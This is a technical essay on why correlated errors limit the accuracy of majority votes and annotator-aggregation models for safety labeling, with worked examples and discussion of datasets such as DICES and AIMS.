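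Holding all the common causes fixed, and not just the correct answer, makes the votes independent. But Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that this puts the competence premise in doubt. On a single item with its specific wording, jurors may be wrong more often than right, and nobody can rule this out without already knowing the correct answer. Over many items, jurors are probably right more often than wrong, but then the wording varies from item to item and correlates their votes. This conflict is easy to overlook when one thinks of items in general to defend competence and of a single item to defend independence.

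### Larger groups that stay fallible

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to let competence depend on the problem, which they define as the correct answer together with all the common causes of the votes. Given the problem, the votes are independent, and every juror is right with the same probability p. For some problems p may be below one half, but for every ε above zero, p must equal ½ + ε at least as often as ½ − ε. For example, jurors may face problems on which they are right only 40% of the time, provided that they face at least as many on which they are right 60% of the time.

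Under these premises, a larger group is still at least as likely to be right as a smaller one, but the probability of a correct majority approaches

P(p > ½) + ½ P(p = ½)

which is below 1 if some problems are misleading. A very large group almost always gets a problem right if its members are more often right than wrong about it, and almost always gets it wrong if they are more often wrong than right. If p is exactly one half, the vote is a coin toss. For example, if economists face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20% of the time, adding more economists makes the majority right at most 80% of the time.

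Larger groups can be less accurate even when the average juror's chance of being right is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which each juror has a 99% chance of being right on the easy half of the problems and a 49% chance on the difficult half. A single juror is right 74% of the time. A majority vote of 101 jurors is right about 71% of the time, and that of a very large jury only 50%, because it almost always gets the difficult problems wrong.

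This is the Eckhardt–Lee model, with correct votes in place of failures. The problem corresponds to the input, and 1 − p is its difficulty θ. Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit in 1985. As developers add versions, the failure rate of a majority-vote system approaches the probability that θ is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half. They also stated a condition on θ that corresponds to the competence condition, and proved that under it a majority does at least as well on average as a single version. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved the stronger result that the majority never gets worse as the group grows through odd sizes.

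Krishna Ladha showed in the 1990s that common causes correlate votes even when jurors do not influence one another, and proved a jury theorem for jurors whom an observer cannot tell apart. Kaniovski studied dependence that pairwise correlations do not fully describe. According to Dietrich and List, earlier models of dependence usually kept Condorcet's conclusion and only slowed the approach to certainty, as long as the correlations were not too high. In their model, all jurors see the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

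### A majority of labeling teams

In the invented labeling example, a team misses 1% of clear harmful items, 30% of hard ones and 60% of misleading ones. A majority of three misses a share 3θ² − 2θ³ of each kind, which comes to

0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.06 × 0.216 + 0.04 × 0.648 = 0.039

or 3.9% of all harmful items. The table gives the results for larger groups.

| Teams voting | Hard items missed | Misleading items missed | All harmful items missed | All missed if independent |
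|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% | 3.9% | 0.75% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% | 3.5% | 0.004% |
| 17 | 4% | 80% | 3.4% | nearly 0% |
| 101 | nearly 0% | 98% | 3.9% | nearly 0% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 4.0% | 0% |

Adding teams helps on hard items, where most teams are right, and hurts on misleading items, where most are wrong. At first the gain is larger than the loss. Beyond 17 teams, so few misses remain on the hard items that total misses start to rise, and 101 teams do about as badly as three. In the limit, the majority is wrong on every misleading item, or 4% of all items.

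This can happen because the example violates Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition. In the example, θ is 0.6 for 4% of items and never 0.4. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a larger majority vote can be worse than a smaller one only if the distribution of θ violates such a condition. In one of their hypothetical populations, seven versions do better than any other number.

Better training could prevent misses that adding teams cannot. If it lowered θ for misleading items from 0.6 to 0.4, the share of harmful items missed by one team would fall only from 5.1% to 4.3%, but the share missed by a majority of nine would fall from 3.5% to 1.7%. With enough teams, the majority would miss almost none. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue that education matters for democracies, although Condorcet's theorem makes it look inessential.

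No majority in this example catches as much as a one-out-of-two system, which misses only 1.99%, but majority votes raise fewer false alarms. In the earlier example with harmless items, at least one of two teams wrongly flags 6.8% of them, whereas a majority of three flags 2.1%. Adding more teams hardly reduces this figure, because nearly all the remaining false alarms are on items that half of all teams would flag, and a majority vote has a 50% chance of flagging each of those regardless of the number of teams.

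### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is a common way to summarize how much information correlated votes carry. Suppose that n jurors all have the same error rate and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Count each juror's error as 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a correct one, and let σ² be its variance. The share of wrong votes in the group then has variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

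For m independent jurors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, n voters are worth n independent votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. As n grows, the number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so even a weak correlation sets a low limit. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand jurors whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. In the labeling example, where ρ is 0.36, nine teams are worth about 2.3 independent votes, and no number of teams is worth more than 2.8.

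The figure of 2.8 effective votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, which does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose that θ is 0.39 for 13% of harmful items and zero for all others. One team still misses 5.1% of harmful items, two teams both miss 1.98% instead of 1.99%, and the correlation is still 0.36, so the effective number of votes is almost unchanged for any number of teams. Yet a majority of 101 teams now misses less than 0.2% of harmful items instead of 3.9%, because θ is below one half for every item. To predict whether more votes will help, a developer needs to know how many items more than half of the teams would miss, which an average correlation does not show.

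### Panels of model judges

Two studies from 2026 calculated the effective number of votes for panels of language models. They are the best measurements available here, but their panels included no human labeling teams.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families. In the main test, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli chose 1,000 items with varying amounts of human disagreement and took the most common answer among 100 annotators as correct. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the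 best single model's 71.8%, and weighting the models by their accuracy raised this only to 72.2%.

Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap to items that are hard for everyone, which probably understates the role of difficulty. The calculation sorts items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, but an item can be easy for people and still mislead most models, so difficulty for models may vary widely within each group. The models also shared at least one bias. On the items all nine got wrong, 51% of the confusions came from labeling an item a contradiction when it wasn't one.

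Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors the humans, because the reference labels are the majority view of the same annotators. On a task with only two labels, no item can count as misleading for them, since their majority answer is correct by definition.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two replies. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five fairly small models with two prompts each. The mean correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences collected for safety training, the same panel was equivalent to 2.9.

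More capable models shared more of their errors. On a general test set, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On the safety data they were right 71% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. With 300 pairs of replies, that difference could be due to chance, but the theory predicts that a majority will do worse than its average member when many items are misleading.

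Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be, and their results support this. On the general test set, a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three strong models, but its majority was right less often (91.5% against 93.3%). On the safety data, however, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority of any panel, at 71.3%.

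The effective number is more useful as a warning against counting each vote as separate evidence. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of replies produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent comparisons. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one part of their data. Treating all the votes as independent produced a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

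### When everyone agrees

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. If errors are independent, a large unanimous panel is almost certainly right, but shared errors make unanimity weaker evidence. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

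Dietrich and List calculate how much confidence a unanimous vote can justify. As another invented example, suppose that one item in ten is harmful, that 4% of harmful items look harmless even to an ideal reader, and that 2% of harmless items look harmful. If a very large number of teams all label an item harmful, the probability that they are right is

(0.1 × 0.96) / (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.84

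and additional teams cannot raise it. In a court that convicts only when guilt is at least 95% certain, a jury with evidence of this quality could never justify a conviction, whatever its size.

Disagreement is not necessarily a bad sign. Sasahara and colleagues consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet in 61% of cases there are at least two advisers on each side.

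Disagreements among voters are still a good place to look for the majority's mistakes. In the labeling example, a majority of three teams misses 3.9% of harmful items, and all three teams are wrong on 1.0%. With nine teams, the majority still misses 3.5%, but all nine are wrong on only 0.04%. The extra teams hardly improve the majority's label, but at least one team votes correctly on nearly every harmful item the majority misses. To find those mistakes, a reviewer would have to check the 17.5% of harmful items on which the nine teams disagree, as well as many harmless ones, and be better than the teams at recognizing misleading items. This can be a lot of work. On Kohli's panel, at least one judge dissented on about 250 of the 280 items that the majority got wrong, but also on about 430 that it got right.

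## Statistical models that infer labels from many annotators

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Statisticians have developed models that estimate how reliable each annotator is, and sometimes how difficult each item is, often without any reference labels. If such a model could also detect the items that most annotators get wrong, a developer could correct shared errors by calculation alone.

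### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure errors in patient records when the patients' true responses were unknown. Applied to labeling, the model assumes that every item has a hidden true label and that every annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each answer for each true label. It also assumes that annotators answer independently of one another once the true label is fixed.

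Suppose an annotator flags 99% of harmful items but also 40% of harmless ones. When she says "harmful", the odds that the item is harmful rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5. When she says "harmless", they fall by a factor of 0.60/0.01, or 60. Multiplying the factors for all the annotators gives the combined odds for the item.

The difficulty is that estimating the matrices requires the true labels, and inferring the labels requires the matrices. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

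1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing her answers with the provisional labels.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, then return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

Agreement among annotators can reveal their error rates if there are enough annotators. With two possible labels, three annotators can answer in eight ways, and the frequencies of these eight patterns give seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates per annotator and the share of harmful items. Two annotators give only three numbers for five unknowns. For a single annotator, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that infinitely many combinations of error rates and true labels fit the data equally well.

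Even with enough annotators, data from people who are right 90% of the time look the same as data from people who are wrong 90% of the time when every true label is reversed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) proves that agreement between pairs of annotators is enough to recover the matrices, apart from such a swap, if each label has at least one annotator who rarely gives it by mistake. Assuming that most annotators do better than chance resolves the swap. But the proof also requires annotators' labels to be independent given the true label, an assumption the paper calls "debatable".

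### Five votes on items of unequal difficulty

Varying difficulty breaks that assumption. In the invented labeling example, a team misses 5.1% of harmful items and wrongly flags 3.9% of harmless ones, so under the assumption, each "harmless" vote divides the odds of harm by 0.961/0.051, or about 19. If half of all items are harmful, five "harmless" votes put the chance that the item is harmful at about 1 in 2.4 million.

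These are averages over clear, hard and misleading items, however. The actual probability that five teams all miss a harmful item is

0.9 × 0.01⁵ + 0.06 × 0.3⁵ + 0.04 × 0.6⁵ = 0.0033

All five teams correctly pass a harmless item with probability 0.87. The chance that an item with five "harmless" votes is harmful is therefore 0.0033/(0.0033 + 0.87), or about 1 in 270. Nearly all of these errors occur on misleading items.

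| Votes for "harmless" and "harmful" | Chance of harm if errors were independent | Actual chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 270 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 3 and 2 | 8% | 57% |

In the last row, most teams say "harmless", but the item is more likely to be harmful. Close votes come almost entirely from tricky items, and in this example 10% of harmful items are tricky, compared with 4% of harmless ones.

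The table assumes that the teams' average error rates are already known. In practice the EM algorithm has to estimate them, and where most teams make the same mistake, it tends to treat their answer as the true label. The estimated error rates are then too low, which makes the model even more overconfident.

### Difficulty in GLAD

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this with a model called GLAD, which gives each item a difficulty of its own. The probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

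P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ, which is always positive, is the item's easiness. An annotator with positive ability is almost certain to label a very easy item correctly. The EM algorithm estimates the abilities, the easiness values and the labels together.

In one simulation of GLAD, half of the 1,000 items were hard. Good labelers got 95% of the hard items right and bad labelers got 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of all items, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but these error rates make sense only if bad labelers outnumbered good ones 25 to 1.) In another test, 20 online workers labeled 160 photographs of smiles as showing either real enjoyment or politeness. GLAD matched two certified experts on 125 of the photographs, compared with 115 for majority voting.

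GLAD cannot represent a misleading item, which competent annotators get wrong more often than right, and this limit matters a great deal for shared errors. As an item gets harder, βⱼ approaches zero and the probability of a correct answer approaches one half, but for an annotator with positive ability it never drops below one half. Even the bad labelers in the simulation were right on 54% of the hard items.

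Suppose that 100 equally able teams label a disguised drug advertisement, and 60 of them call it harmless. Under GLAD, the only explanation is that the item is harmless and fairly hard, with each team having a 60% chance of being right. The odds in favor of "harmless" are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If only five teams label the item and split three to two for "harmless", the same 60% chance gives odds of 1.5 to 1. These odds still favor the wrong label, but they are much closer to even than those from Dawid–Skene.

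GLAD can also use trusted labels by fixing the labels of items whose answers are known, which improves its estimates of annotators' ability. But each item has a separate easiness parameter, so a trusted label showing that one disguised advertisement is harmful does not help identify the next one as misleading.

### Models that allow most annotators to be wrong

Later models remove the floor at one half. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, each item has a confusion matrix as well as each worker. The probability that worker i gives answer k to item j, when the true label is c, is proportional to

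exp(σᵢ(c, k) + τⱼ(c, k))

where σᵢ describes the worker and τⱼ the item. A large enough τⱼ can draw nearly everyone toward the same wrong answer. Without the item matrices, the model reduces to Dawid–Skene.

*Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (Hong, 2017) sorts items into a few difficulty levels and gives each worker a separate confusion matrix for each level. One version assumes from the start that every worker has a very low success rate on the hardest level. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also adds item effects, because the Dawid–Skene model fails to reproduce patterns in real ratings.

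All these models can describe a misleading item, but they have to infer from the votes which items are misleading. A 60–40 vote for "harmless" fits a fairly hard harmless item and a misleading harmful item equally well. Zhou and colleagues penalize extreme values of τⱼ to keep the model from fitting noise. If all the workers are equally competent, the penalty favors the milder explanation, in which the majority is right.

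When annotators differ in ability, all of these models, and GLAD too, can favor a minority label over the majority's if the workers who chose it have been right on most other items. This requires that some annotators label the misleading items correctly and that accuracy on ordinary items helps identify them. It fails if the best annotators mislabel the misleading items as often as everyone else does.

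*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common case in safety data where the label that matters most is also the rarer one. GLAD gives each annotator the same accuracy on both labels for equally difficult items. The paper's model, CC-Rasch, gives each annotator a separate ability and each item a separate difficulty for each label. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, so it can fall below one half.

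On 16 datasets with two labels, CC-Rasch found 86% of the items with the rarer label on average, compared with 73% for majority voting, 81% for Dawid–Skene and 72% for GLAD. Part of this gain comes from assigning the rarer label more often. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, CC-Rasch found 96% of the items with the rarer label, compared with 97% for Dawid–Skene. Its F1 score, averaged over both classes, was 92 out of 100, compared with 98 for Dawid–Skene.

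Singer and colleagues also gave two other methods, one a version of Dawid–Skene, trusted labels for a growing share of the items. On the most imbalanced datasets, CC-Rasch still found more of the rare class without any trusted labels than these methods did with them. This is limited evidence against trusted labels, because the other methods used them only to estimate each annotator's average error rates, which are little help in identifying the items that everyone gets wrong.

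A model can use a trusted label to correct other items only if it can connect them, for example through item features such as slang or a resemblance to advertising. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* describes a model in which an annotator's accuracy varies with the data she observes. If experts find that most advertisements of a certain kind are harmful although the teams labeled them safe, a model with a feature that identifies that kind can apply the correction to the rest. Without the experts' labels, the features would show only that the teams vote differently on such items.

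### Correlated annotators

Another approach models the dependence between annotators directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from physics in which each pair of judges can tend to agree more than the true label explains. Agreement between two closely linked judges then counts for less, which corrects for counting nearly the same vote twice. If all the judges are linked, however, it is hard to separate their common tendency from the true label.

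Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to make that separation for language models that judge answers. Their model includes both true quality and hidden confounders, such as a shared bias toward long answers. The method first estimates which judges are directly linked. For yes-or-no and preference judgments, it then forms three groups of judges that should be independent once quality and the confounders are fixed. It treats these groups like three annotators in the Dawid–Skene model and uses their joint pattern of scores to estimate the hidden factors. On 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods.

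The calculation recovers several factors without showing which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that quality causes the strongest variation shared by all judges. Where this assumption may fail, they suggest using a small set of items rated by people to identify the quality factor. The assumption could easily fail for harm labels, because how harmful a text looks may influence every team more than how harmful it is.

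If a developer knows that 20 annotators share a manager and 20 others do not, the developer can treat them as two groups and look for items on which the groups disagree. This can expose only errors that one group makes and the other does not. Hong mentions an earlier model that infers communities of workers from the labels, but it groups workers by their confusion matrices, which do not show whether two workers mislabel the same items.

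### Shared bias in JABER

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, ask when a project should stop collecting more opinions on a label and pay for a different kind of check. Their model keeps track of two unknowns together, whether the current label is correct and whether a shared bias is at work. In the simplest case, a new reviewer supports the current label with these log-odds:

- correct label, no bias: w
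- wrong label, no bias: −w
- correct label, with a bias in its favor: w + d
- wrong label, with a bias in its favor: −w + d

Here w measures how informative a review is, and d measures how strong the bias is. If d is greater than w, reviewers support the wrong label more often than not. A method that treats the reviews as independent then assigns the wrong label a probability that approaches 1 as reviews accumulate.

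If d is exactly 2w, a wrong label with bias and a correct label without it receive support at the same rate, so no number of reviews can distinguish them. Suppose the label is initially as likely to be correct as wrong, and the bias is present 20% of the time. Further reviews rule out the other two possibilities, and the probability that the label is correct settles at 80%. A different kind of check can distinguish the remaining two if the bias affects it more or less strongly, relative to how informative it is, than it affects the reviews.

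A near tie like this occurs in real data. On trick questions from LLMBar, which compares models' judgments with human preferences, follow-up judgments supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones, so they gave almost no information about whether an initial choice was correct.

In the main test, models checked 40 factual claims after reading background information that was sometimes wrong. One false claim said that *The Hobbit* did not come out on September 21, 1937. The background wrongly gave the date as September 22, and both inexpensive checks accepted the claim. The system estimated a 76% probability that this label was correct, but it still ran a final check with a model that had not read the background and searched for its own evidence. That check corrected the label.

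JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and the version that ignored shared bias made one. A fixed rule that asked for a second label, and for the final check if the two labels disagreed, also made no errors but cost 44% more. Most of the protection evidently came from a check that did not share the misleading background. Yang and colleagues also needed 16 claims with known answers to set the strength of the bias. A labeling project would need trusted labels for the same purpose, and a reviewer who does not share the teams' blind spots.

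### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

The disguised advertisements in the labeling example are for drugs, but advertisements with exactly the same wording could really be for party supplies. The teams would read the same words in both cases, so they would vote the same way, about 60 to 40 for "harmless". The majority would usually be wrong if the advertisements were for drugs and right if they were for party supplies, and no analysis of the votes can show the developer which they are for.

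Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove this in general for AI agents, and the argument applies equally to people. They assume that an item's true label influences the answers only through a representation the agents share, such as how the item looks to them. The answers then show how the agents respond to each appearance, but not how often items with that appearance are actually harmful. Adding agents or combining their answers differently does not change this. A model like Dawid–Skene can recover a hidden class that explains the agreement, but we cannot test from the answers whether that class is the true label.

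The proof also gives a minimum error rate. If 30% of the advertisements with a certain look are for drugs and the rest are for party supplies, any rule based on the votes mislabels at least 30% of those advertisements.

Some outside checking helps, but it matters which items the expert checks. Suppose that an expert reviews everything that at least one of two teams flagged. In the labeling example, with 10,000 harmful items, the expert would confirm 9,179 that both teams caught and 311 that only the first team caught, plus another 311 that only the second caught. Chang and Zhang show that if catching an item makes the other team no less likely to catch it, the teams have jointly missed at least

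311 × 311 / 9,179 ≈ 11

harmful items. This is the estimate that biologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping, and it would be about right if the teams' errors were independent. The true number of joint misses is 199. The lower bound is correct, but a developer who took it for an estimate would be badly misled.

To estimate the joint misses without making assumptions about the teams, a developer has to check a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. The sample needed for a given precision does not grow with the number of teams, but it may have to be large because joint misses are rare. With 100 harmless items for every harmful one, about one unflagged item in 4,700 would be a joint miss. The developer can find misses faster by sampling suspicious kinds of items more heavily, as long as every unflagged item has a known chance of selection.

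## What disagreement and relabeling reveal about hard safety cases

Votes show which items some annotators get wrong, but votes alone cannot reveal a mistake that every team makes. A few projects have collected about a hundred ratings of a single item, enough to estimate its difficulty θ(x) fairly well.

### Estimating difficulty from repeated ratings

Suppose n annotators, drawn separately from one population, label an item, and k of them contradict a trusted reference label. Then k/n estimates θ for that item. The estimate may be too high or too low in any one case, but it is right on average.

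Joint failure depends on θ², and the obvious estimate, (k/n)², is too high. Its average value is

θ² + θ(1 − θ)/n

The reason is that (k/n)² is the chance of picking two wrong annotators when the same person can come up twice, and a person who is wrong always fails together with herself. Counting only pairs of different people removes the excess. The share of such pairs in which both are wrong is

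k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

and its average value is exactly θ². If one of three annotators is wrong, no two of them are wrong together, so this estimate is 0, while squaring one third gives 0.11. For an item with θ = 0.1, squaring gives 0.04 on average with three annotators, four times the true value of 0.01. With 100 annotators it gives 0.0109, which is close enough for most purposes.

Averaging the pair estimate over a representative sample of harmful items gives E[θ²], the rate at which two annotators both miss the same item. Subtracting the square of the average miss rate leaves Var(θ), the part the product rule omits. The same calculation works for false alarms on harmless items.

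The correction matters because most datasets have few ratings per item. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried to predict from the text alone how much an item's ratings would vary. They used collections of offensive language, hate speech and toxic comments with about 4, 11 and 5 ratings per item, and their best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31. These correlations must be low partly because the variance of four or five ratings is noisy. Still, a developer who wants to know which items are difficult will have to pay for repeated ratings.

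### A hundred ratings per conversation

The best record of this kind is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research, which contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. The other has 350 conversations, and the same 123 people in the United States rated all of them. The researchers discarded the work of 19 of these raters as unreliable, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

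Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Of the 36,400 remaining ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. If "unsafe" is correct, then excluding the unsure raters, θ, the chance that a rater is wrong, is about 35/96, or 0.36. The share of pairs in which both raters were wrong is (35 × 34)/(96 × 95), or 0.13.

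These estimates depend on the raters as well as on the conversation. Seventy percent of Black raters called the reply unsafe, but only 36% of White raters did, so a team recruited mainly from one group could have a very different θ from one recruited mainly from the other.

How much does difficulty vary across all 350 conversations? Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, published agreement figures that allow a rough answer. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Let u(x) be the probability that a random rater calls conversation x unsafe, and let p be the average of u. Two raters disagree about x with probability 2u(1 − u), and by chance they would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Comparing the two gives, for a large number of ratings with two possible labels,

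α ≈ Var(u) / (p(1 − p))

Alpha was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between the two groups, so it was about 0.17 overall. With p at 0.33, the variance of u is about 0.038 and its standard deviation is about 0.19. So for a typical conversation, roughly 14% to 52% of raters would say "unsafe". This calculation leaves out the few unsure ratings.

The error rate θ is u for a harmless conversation and 1 − u for a harmful one. Part of the variance of u comes from the difference between harmful and harmless conversations, so the variance of θ within these two classes, averaged over both, is at most 0.038. For two individual raters, varying difficulty therefore adds at most about four percentage points to the joint error rate that the product rule predicts within each class, which is small for raters who disagree this often.

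### From individual raters to teams

The mistakes of two labeling teams would overlap more than those of two individual labelers, because voting within each team cancels members' random slips and leaves mostly the mistakes they have in common. The vote pushes θ, the chance of missing a given item, toward 0 or 1. If each member has a 36% chance of missing the lynching reply, a team of three that votes will miss it 30% of the time, and a team of nine 20%. If each member had a 64% chance of missing it, those figures would be 70% and 80%.

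*GRASP* shows how strong this effect can be. For every conversation, Prabhakaran and colleagues took the most common answer among the 47 men and the most common answer among the 57 women. Alpha between these two votes was 0.80, compared with 0.175 between individuals. Individuals agreed only a little more than they would have by chance, but the two groups' votes were almost the same.

Expert labels allow an estimate of how often both votes were wrong. A trust and safety expert labeled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts verified the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%.

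If the men's vote and the women's vote also each differ from the experts on 34% of conversations, their error rates add up to 68 percentage points. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most 50%, so an alpha of 0.80 means the two votes differ on at most 10% of conversations. Exactly one vote is wrong in each of those conversations, so they account for at most 10 of the 68 points. At least 58 points must therefore come from conversations that both votes get wrong. Each of these counts twice, once in each error rate, so they make up at least 29% of all conversations.

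Under the product rule, both votes would be wrong on 12% of the conversations. The observed rate differs partly because the crowd missed harm far more often than it raised false alarms. If half of the conversations were unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, two votes that failed independently within the safe and unsafe classes would both be wrong on about 18%.

Most real teams are much smaller than these two groups, so their votes would contain more random error and overlap less. Recruitment also matters, since alpha between the vote of the 25 White raters and that of the other 79 was only 0.55.

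The estimate also depends heavily on whose labels count as correct. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are a sensible test of whether the crowd applied the company's policy, but some of the disputed conversations may have no settled answer. If the majority label of all 104 raters counted as correct instead, the men's and women's votes could never both be wrong, because a label that wins a majority in both groups also wins overall.

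### Careless ratings and unanimous mistakes

Carelessness distorts the estimates in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose that a share c of all ratings are no better than coin tosses. The observed error rate is then

(1 − c)θ + c/2

When c is 20%, the apparent difficulty of an item that no attentive rater would get wrong rises from 0 to 0.10, while that of a misleading item falls from 0.60 to 0.58. The differences between items shrink by a fifth, so the apparent variance of θ shrinks by 36%. Careless raters make more mistakes, but their mistakes look more independent. A team that removes careless mistakes by voting or checking its work will therefore share more of its errors with other teams than the individual ratings suggest.

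Removing careless raters can also remove careful ones, because someone who often disagrees may be careless or may be the only person to notice a problem the others miss. Homan and colleagues looked for people who repeatedly gave the same answer, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with other raters unusually often. They sensibly checked the response patterns by hand before excluding anyone. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they cannot yet separate sincere disagreement from noise.

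Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem when researchers have no expert labels and use the majority label as the reference. A harmful conversation that 80% of raters call safe then gets a difficulty of 0.2 instead of 0.8. If all of them call it safe, it gets a difficulty of 0, the lowest possible.

With few annotators, unanimity is common even on hard items. Five annotators who each have a 60% chance of missing a harmful item will all miss it about 8% of the time. If each has a 30% chance of missing it, all five will catch it about 17% of the time. A set of "easy" items chosen by unanimity will therefore include some that are hard and some that every annotator got wrong.

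### Prompts that a classifier found uncertain

A developer can have a second team relabel existing data instead of collecting many ratings. AIMS, the dataset from *Paved with True Intents*, is a useful case because its creators sought out difficult prompts.

The researchers started from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and replies from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of its English training data, ran them on the rest, and selected prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix labels 70.1% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning that their wording uses tricks for getting around safeguards. An appendix also describes the prompts as ones that a strong classifier had got wrong, but the procedure selects for uncertainty, whether or not the classifiers' verdict matched the original label.

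Six university students relabeled the prompts in October 2025. They didn't see the old labels or one another's answers, but they used the original dataset's definitions of harm. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and chose one of four grades of harm. The researchers later reduced these grades to safe or harmful. The final dataset has 1,275 prompts.

The new label matched the old one on 72.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%), as we would expect if the disguises had fooled the people or systems that produced the old labels.

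The old labels, however, come from *WildGuard*, in which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had language models write most of the prompts. They usually labeled each of these according to whether they had asked for a harmful or a harmless prompt. For prompts from real users, they relied on an automatic moderation service. AIMS therefore mainly compares students' labels with automated ones rather than with labels from a human team.

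Most of the new labels are not team labels either, since only 225 prompts had more than one annotator and the other 1,050 depend on one student's judgment. On the 225 prompts, chance-corrected agreement was κ = 0.55 (κ works much like alpha). If about half of these prompts were harmful, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of them. That is not far below the 27.5% of prompts on which the new labels differ from the old, so many of the changes may reflect only ordinary variation between annotators.

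Two details of the procedure could have raised or lowered the figure. Each student worked on a separate slice of the range from 0.35 to 0.65, so one unusually strict student could have changed many labels in a single slice. The project also dropped 11% of the annotations, mostly because students had flagged the prompts as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label, which removed some of the hardest cases.

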